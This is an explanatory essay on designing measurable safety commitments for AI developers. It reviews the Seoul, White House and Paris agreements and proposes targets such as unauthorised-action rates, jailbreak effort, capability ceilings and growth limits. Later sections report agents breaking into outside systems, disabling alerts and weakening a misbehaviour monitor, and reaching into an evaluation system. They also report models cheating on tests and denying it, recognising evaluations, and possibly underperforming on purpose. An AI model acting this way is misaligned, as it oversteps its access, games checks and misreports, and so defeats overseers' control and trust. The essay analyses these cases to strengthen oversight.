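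Downs and colleagues warn that governments may meet their treaty targets only because they promised what they would have done anyway. They compare treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. An orchestra that rehearses less can still avoid mistakes by playing easier pieces, so counting wrong notes doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

A model of a trade agreement shows why deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. The threat of suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, and even the threat of ending the agreement permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The history of trade rules fits this pattern. Governments authorised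 retaliation only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, but when they made deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

Partners can learn much more from a party's early successes when the targets are harder. Suppose they think a party is equally likely to be careful or careless. If a careful party meets a weak target 99 per cent of the time and a careless one 95 per cent, five successes in a row raise the probability that the party is careful only from 50 to 55 per cent. With a harder target that a careful party meets 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent, five successes raise it to 95 per cent. However, a careful party would miss at least one of the five harder targets about 41 per cent of the time, so the partners would need to tolerate an occasional miss.

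Frankel's advice largely holds despite the objection, because he counts an early agreement as a success only if it changes what governments do, even slightly. Parties can test for this by comparing the first target with a forecast of what would happen without it. The Montreal Protocol suggests that a modest start can lead to stronger commitments. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that its first CFC limits mostly recorded cuts that countries were already prepared to make. But its members later agreed to stop making CFCs altogether, and the treaty restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined.

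## What AI developers have promised jointly

So far, AI developers have mostly promised one another procedures, along with a few actions, rather than results such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions by their agents. Their main joint commitments, all voluntary, are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and two agreements from late 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

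| Agreement | Companies | Governments | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China | Britain and South Korea announced the commitments but promised nothing themselves | The Chinese developer DeepSeek |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | President Trump signed it | Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States |
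| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten at first, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Six at first, including France and Canada. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined within a day | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call are international. The Accord is American, but most of the companies that train the world's most capable models have signed it.

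### Seoul: each company sets its own threshold

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text the 16 companies agreed to. By February 2025, the British government had added more companies to its page on the commitments (2024).

| Clause | What each company promises | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France | Action |
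| I | Assess the risks of its models, including before release | Process |
| II | Set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Process |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Process |
| IV | Plan what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | Process, with a conditional action |
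| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Action, with no amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Process |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would add too much risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Action |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks and its compliance | Action |

Clause IV comes closest to an outcome target, because a company that follows it will keep risk below a stated threshold. But each company chooses its own threshold. If the signatories had agreed on one and on how to measure it, the clause would have been a verifiable promise of results. The definitions at the end of the text require that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". However, a company can base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or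 something else, so two companies' thresholds may not be comparable.

A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. If a new model exceeds the threshold, the company can raise the threshold, give its reasons, and arguably still keep its commitment, though rivals would at least see the change.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord's four "layers of controls and audits", which had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. The table matches these deadlines to the layers, using the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

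| Layer | Kind | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use | Process | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Process | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Process | Hire one by 31 December |
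| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Process | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

None of the layers contains a number that a company's models must reach, but the first does mention a result. Its controls are meant to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. If this happens again in 2027, the company will have broken its promise if it promised that its models would not do this, but it may have kept its promise if it promised only to have controls with that purpose. The company would surely prefer the second reading, which also fits the grammar better.

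The auditor's task has a similar weakness, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a filter to stop half of dangerous requests and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that it is working. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually define what a control has to achieve.

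The December deadlines are an improvement because a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by 1 January, and a false claim to have done so would be easy to expose. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of the listed milestones specifies how much an auditor may see. Eurostat found in Greece how much this access matters. The auditors also report to a committee of the company's own board, so the other signatories may never learn the findings.

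Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the controls and reviews should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. The signatories called these measures necessary whether or not the law required them, and accepted that it might make sense to make them law later. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes this as a light regulatory approach, adopted as calls for stricter rules grew.

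### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting text is longer than the Accord and covers governments as well as companies. The main promises below come from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Who | Promise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Process |
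| Everyone | Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Action |
| Everyone | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on the standards |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Action |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Process |
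| Developers | Build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use | Action |
| Developers | Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Process |
| Everyone | Share information about serious incidents, and set up early warning systems | Process |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Process |

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is the most concrete. A developer could demonstrate one to an evaluator, who could see whether the model stopped. The strength of the promise to follow national standards depends on the standards themselves, and a country without any would have nothing to enforce.

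The passage on incidents may be the most useful for outcome targets, because the signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Companies can't compare their incident rates, or promise to limit them, until they know what counts as an incident. But the signatories did not commit to completing a classification, and the text contains no deadlines.

Governments published slightly different versions of the declaration. In the French and Dutch texts, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same passage without "verification". Canada may have posted an earlier draft. The lists of signatories also differ: the Japanese company Sakana AI is on Canada's list but not on the Dutch one, which has nine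 companies.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports the French AI safety group CeSIA's objection that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement, and also notes the absence of shared risk limits. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, similarly said that such promises never work without regulators to follow them up, though he did not object to the declaration's contents.

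Regular reviews helped the Helsinki declaration succeed without legal force, but the Paris signatories have not scheduled any. Penalties would not help much with the present wording, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to support evaluation where it was "appropriate".

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Before any of these agreements, companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and the total eventually reached 16. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani wrote a detailed scoring guide for the commitments and applied it to what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but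 the average was slightly above 50 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that someone would have to steal to copy it. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

A zero means that outsiders had no evidence that the company had kept its promise to protect its weights. The company may still have protected them, since the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. But for a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise, the lack of evidence is nearly as bad as a broken promise.

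The Seoul commitments can be judged partly on whether the frameworks exist. By late 2025 twelve companies had published one, so at least four signatories had not. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

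SaferAI's standard is much stricter than the text the companies signed, so a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a company broke four-fifths of its promises. But one of the gaps, that the companies had generally not stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, is directly relevant to the Seoul text. Clause II allows thresholds without numbers, but the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, and this is harder without numbers.

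At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Checking this promise did not require a long list of criteria, because the institute knew whether it had received a model. Promises to do something for a named recipient are easier to check than promises to manage risk well, and a few of the newer commitments, such as sharing incident reports, could be written this way.

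### A request for ways to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, some of them prominent, signed an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same problem the communities around the polluted lake faced.

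The signers of the frontier lab employee open letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why people with very different views of the danger could sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

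In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and eventually internationally, including with China. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown. Chinese officials and state media treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

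### The antitrust problem

On 18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, including plain deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. A cartel like the one in Green and Porter's model is the standard example. If rival developers promised one another to train new models more slowly, customers could argue that the promise was much like a cartel agreement. The customers would still have to show that the developers had made an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea is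 weak evidence of one.

A good motive might not protect a real agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price for work. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The court replied that this was an argument against competition itself, which they should take to Congress.

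The legal risk probably depends on the type of promise. A shared start date for training directly limits what companies produce and when. A shared limit on unauthorised actions looks more like an ordinary safety standard, because each company can release models as often as it likes if the models stay within the limit. It could still delay products, and courts have not ruled on either kind of promise between AI developers. If a government imposed the limit, the companies would face much less risk, because they would be following a law rather than an agreement with each other.

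Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for sharing incident reports or agreeing on tests, but it would be a weak defence for a joint slowdown, because private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers can sue whatever the regulators think.

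### Six weeks or three days?

A company can slow down without making an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably models do what their developers intend).

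Delaying the training run was an action, because a developer directly controls the start date. The result most outsiders cared about was when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone their arrival by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so when training starts in January it can use whatever the company has learned since.

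Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them for as long as AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
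|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait does more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model. The figures are medians of very wide distributions, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement to a model.

Häggström (2026), who wants a full stop, calls the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and compares the policy to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland sees some value in practising the waiting period but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international deal.

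Amodei's case for acting alone is that good practices spread. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him recalling that he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that after a few did so, those companies took more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster.

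Lifland's estimate also leaves out the security work that Anthropic said the delay was for. Six weeks of that work could be very useful even if the delay didn't change when dangerous capabilities arrived. But Anthropic did not name a result that the work should achieve, so outsiders can't judge its value. Waiting won't settle the argument about timing either, because nobody can observe when those capabilities would have arrived if training had begun in November.

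## Outcome targets for AI safety and how to measure them

Anthropic could have set an outcome target for its six weeks of security work, such as doubling the time an expert needs to get past its model's safeguards. AI developers could jointly commit to at least four kinds of outcome target: how often their agents act without permission, how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, how capable a model may be before certain protections exist, and how fast capabilities may grow. The table gives a draft definition of each, with illustrative limits.

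| Target | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Actions that agents take without permission | Tasks the agents carry out | Six months | At most 1 per 10,000 |
| Effort to defeat safeguards | Hours that expert attackers work | General ways past the safeguards that they find | Before release, then every three months | At least 40 hours each |
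| Capability ceiling | Test runs in which a model takes over a defended network | All completed runs, each with the same budget | The month before anyone first uses the model | At most 1 in 10, unless stated protections are in place |
| Growth in capability | Longest task that the developer's best model can usually do at the end of the period | The same measure at the start | Twelve months | At most 2 |

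### Unauthorised actions by agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress responded two days later with a bill that would require companies to report such incidents to the government within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not cover it. A better rule would cover any action that reaches a system the developer doesn't control, wherever the action began.

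Current proposals focus more on reporting incidents than on limiting how often they occur. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, want to make incident reporting compulsory (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). OpenAI plans to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure.

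For now, OpenAI publishes individual cases, which can't be turned into a rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. That is a sensible way to help other researchers, but as a result a common, familiar fault may produce fewer reports than a rare, surprising one. A single report can also cover many events. In one case, an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, and a counting rule would have to specify whether that is one incident or 27.

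Developers often discover incidents late and then take more time to disclose them. Of the first six problems OpenAI reported under its new policy, it found three on 25 May and published them 16 weeks later, on 16 September, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In October it disclosed two incidents it rated "critical" that had taken it months to discover or disclose. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

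These delays matter for any target with a deadline. Suppose half of all incidents are discovered within three months of occurring, and half of the remainder in each three months after that. A count that closes on the last day of a quarter will include only about 28 per cent of that quarter's incidents. If the parties wait another six months, it will include about 82 per cent.

A limit on *reported* incidents would also penalise developers that look for them. Suppose one company's agents take 10 unauthorised actions and its monitors catch nine, while a rival's agents take 20 and its monitors catch six. The rival reports fewer incidents and appears safer. If the rival improves its monitoring, its reported figure could rise even if its agents behave better.

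This effect can be large. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in the logs of another. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the logs that contained a violation. When it also read the full reasoning that the other model had written while working, it missed 51 per cent, even though that model's behaviour was the same. OpenAI did not disclose how many logs there were or why the monitor did worse, so the exact figures may not carry over to other monitors.

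Agents can also interfere with the count of unauthorised actions by weakening the monitor that detects them. Ghaffary (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned off alerts and weakened a system that flags AI misbehaviour during two internal coding tasks, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. An agreement should count any weakening of the monitor as an unauthorised action.

The parties can correct for missed violations if they know what share the monitor misses. To estimate this, an outside reviewer could plant known violations in the logs and see how many the monitor finds. If it finds 80 per cent, a count of 16 suggests about 20 real violations. The correction works only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the real ones. When AISI studied models that cheat on tests, it similarly checked its detector against examples that staff had identified by hand, and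 it still described its results as lower bounds.

The choice of denominator also matters, because tasks are getting longer. An agent that works for eight hours has more chances to overstep than one that works for ten minutes. If the typical task doubled in length and agents were just as careful, the rate per task would roughly double. A developer could then lower it by splitting each job into smaller tasks. Counting a fixed number of commands as one task would prevent both problems.

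Some testers do publish rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models pursued a high score instead of doing the task they had been set. Over 25 test scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest rate, equal to 80 per 10,000, is far above the illustrative limit, but the scenarios tempt models to cheat in a way that ordinary work mostly doesn't. Such tests are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in use.

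### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. A *jailbreak* is a way around these safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works for a wide range of requests. AISI measures how long its own experts take to find one. Between two generations of models, that time rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The figure dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover the current models.

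AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so a promise that a model can't be jailbroken would have been false for all of them. A promise about how much effort a jailbreak takes could have been true for some. This measure also meets Frankel's control condition fairly well. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that differences between systems usually reflect how much effort and money each company put into its defences.

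AISI provides the measurement but has not set a limit based on it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models further. A minimum effort could be one of these thresholds.

The parties should use several teams and average their results, because a single team may find a jailbreak quickly by luck. If a model meets the illustrative limit exactly and jailbreaks turn up at random, one team has a 22 per cent chance of finding one within 10 hours, while four independent teams would have only about a 2 per cent chance of averaging less than 10 hours.

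The number of hours also depends on the team. One with good tools and experience of the same company's models will be faster than a new one, and attackers can now have AI agents do much of the searching. A budget in dollars, covering both people and computing, would stay useful for longer than a number of hours. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else needs almost no effort to break the model until the developer fixes it. An agreement could limit the number of days that a known jailbreak may go unfixed.

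The share of attacks that succeed is an alternative target that testers can measure cheaply, but a low share can still leave a model vulnerable to repeated attempts. Gray Swan also tested attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. They worked 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At the 2.3 per cent rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding within 30 tries and a 90 per cent chance within 100.

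This target hardly applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A user can run such a model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. For these models, a limit on capability may be the only useful target.

### A ceiling on dangerous capability

Under its own safety framework, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its then-unreleased Astra model and had stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Clause IV of the Seoul commitments calls for this kind of promise, but it is hard to check because "many" and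 "hardened" leave a lot to the company's judgment.

AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, could make such a ceiling more precise. It simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in, and the model's goal is to take control of the part that holds the company's research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes results with the models' safeguards switched off. Switching them off is right for a capability test because thieves or insiders may obtain a model without them.

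*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough to put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, far over a ceiling of 1 in 10.

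These figures don't measure a model's chance of breaking into a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons. The simulated network was small, had no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and ran with one important Windows protection turned off. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". For an agreement, it may be enough that the test separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, as long as every developer's models are tested on the same version.

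#### Scores depend on the tester's effort

A tester's budget can determine whether a model passes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A tester who stopped every run at 70 million tokens would have seen only about half succeed. For an earlier and easier network, AISI plots the number of steps a model completes against the number of tokens it has used, which is more informative than a single score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish that network, did so in three of ten attempts.

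A developer trying to stay under a ceiling would have reason to put little effort into testing and stop early. The agreement should therefore set a minimum testing budget and let an outside tester try to improve the score. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and verifying that it is under the ceiling requires an upper bound. To allow for this, the parties can set the ceiling below the level that worries them.

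Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on two sets of tasks from another testing company, including attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| Irregular, easy tasks | 14% | 63% |
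| Irregular, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, elite tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular, full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The parties have to name the test before they see the scores, because a developer could truthfully cite the elite tasks as evidence of no change, while a critic could cite Zero Energy as evidence of a complete change. They should also use a test with several levels. Models went from failing every attempt at Zero Energy to succeeding on every attempt in a single generation, so earlier scores gave no warning that they were close to the maximum. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

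#### What a ceiling leaves out

A developer can't easily hold down one dangerous capability while improving everything else. AISI sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In practice, the ceiling would therefore mostly determine when a company must have its protections ready. The promise is an outcome target below the ceiling and a commitment to act above it, so the list of protections deserves as much attention as the score.

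A ceiling also covers only the companies that accept it. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tests. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but it did not know whether the smaller gap would last after the big advances of 2026. If the leading developers kept a capability behind strong protections and open-weight developers did not join the agreement, anyone might be able to download a model with the same capability within about a year.

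### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, CAISI, a federal testing centre, could make companies set bounds on their "rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into development, and then keep to them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Companies would specify the bounds themselves, so a lot would depend on whether CAISI could reject loose ones. The quoted wording also doesn't define growth. Amodei has separately called for a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors.

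Benchmark scores, the obvious measure, stop tracking progress once models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI, a research group, runs a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath Tier 4. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. If developers had promised in 2025 to raise their scores by no more than 20 percentage points a year, they would have broken the promise by then, but they could not have broken it again because the top score could rise by only another 2.4 points.

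Epoch's capabilities index is meant to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's expected score is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula turns the FrontierMath scores into equal steps of capability. On that scale, a second improvement as large as the one from 5 to 97.6 per cent would raise the score only to 99.997 per cent. When models outgrow one benchmark, the index can rely on harder ones, provided that enough models have taken both. But its units have no natural meaning, so it would be hard to explain why the parties had chosen a limit of, say, 10 points a year instead of 15. The value also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

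METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a more intuitive unit. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and AISI later found a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks. A limit on the growth of the time horizon would at least be easy to understand. It too needs a supply of harder tests, because measuring a horizon of several weeks requires tasks that take skilled people weeks.

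A one-year limit would be difficult to enforce even with a good set of tasks. If each measurement of the horizon were uncertain by a factor of 2, as the American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests were, the ratio between two measurements would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. If the parties agreed on a limit of one doubling a year and wanted to keep false alarms at 2.5 per cent, they could find a breach only when measured growth exceeded 5.3-fold. If a developer ignored the limit and kept to the eight-month doubling time, its horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and the breach would go undetected about 90 per cent of the time. Using the same tasks for both measurements would help, because some of the errors would cancel. Measuring over a longer period would also help, but the limit is meant to slow growth before it is too late to respond.

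An agreement must also specify whose growth it limits. A company that is two years behind can grow very fast without raising the capability of the world's best AI. If every developer had the same percentage limit, the leader would keep its lead permanently, and rivals would be unlikely to agree to that. Parties could instead promise that no new model will exceed the best existing one by more than a set amount. This would let other developers catch up, but it would also give them less reason to slow down.

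Developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, as AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter that Inc. Russia summarises. A limit on released models would therefore miss much of the growth and might encourage companies to keep models to themselves.

The bill's alternative, a limit on inputs, would be easier to check. MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, calls the computing used in training a useful but imperfect proxy for capability in its *Summary*. It is imperfect partly because methods improve. If a developer needs half as much computing each year for the same result, a fixed limit still allows as much progress as doubling the computing every year would.

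Another input is the share of AI research that AI does. The AISI letter reports that in August 2026 Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A cap on that share would limit the process that many people fear, and it could give early warning, since automation comes before the growth it causes. But the figure is Anthropic's own, and another company might judge "most of the work" differently.

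Timing may be a bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act than measurement. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the time horizon doubled every eight months, it would grow almost fivefold before the limit applied.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software to detect an emissions test. Exame reports on a November 2026 OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts on one test, depending on the model. The range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in the analysed sessions from real use of a coding tool.

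A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but if it does, the effect on a measured rate could be large. Suppose a model oversteps in 1 per cent of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 80 per cent of test runs and 10 per cent of real tasks, the measured rate will be 0.2 per cent, while the real rate is 0.9 per cent. More test runs would not correct this error. On a capability test, a model could deliberately do badly and so appear to be safely below a ceiling.

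Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. Cheating like this can inflate a capability score and is also an unauthorised action.

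Until recently, the best way to find out what a model was doing was to read the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The evidence for relying on this reasoning was always mixed. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the reasoning without being mentioned in it, and that many of these explanations were faithful by other measures.

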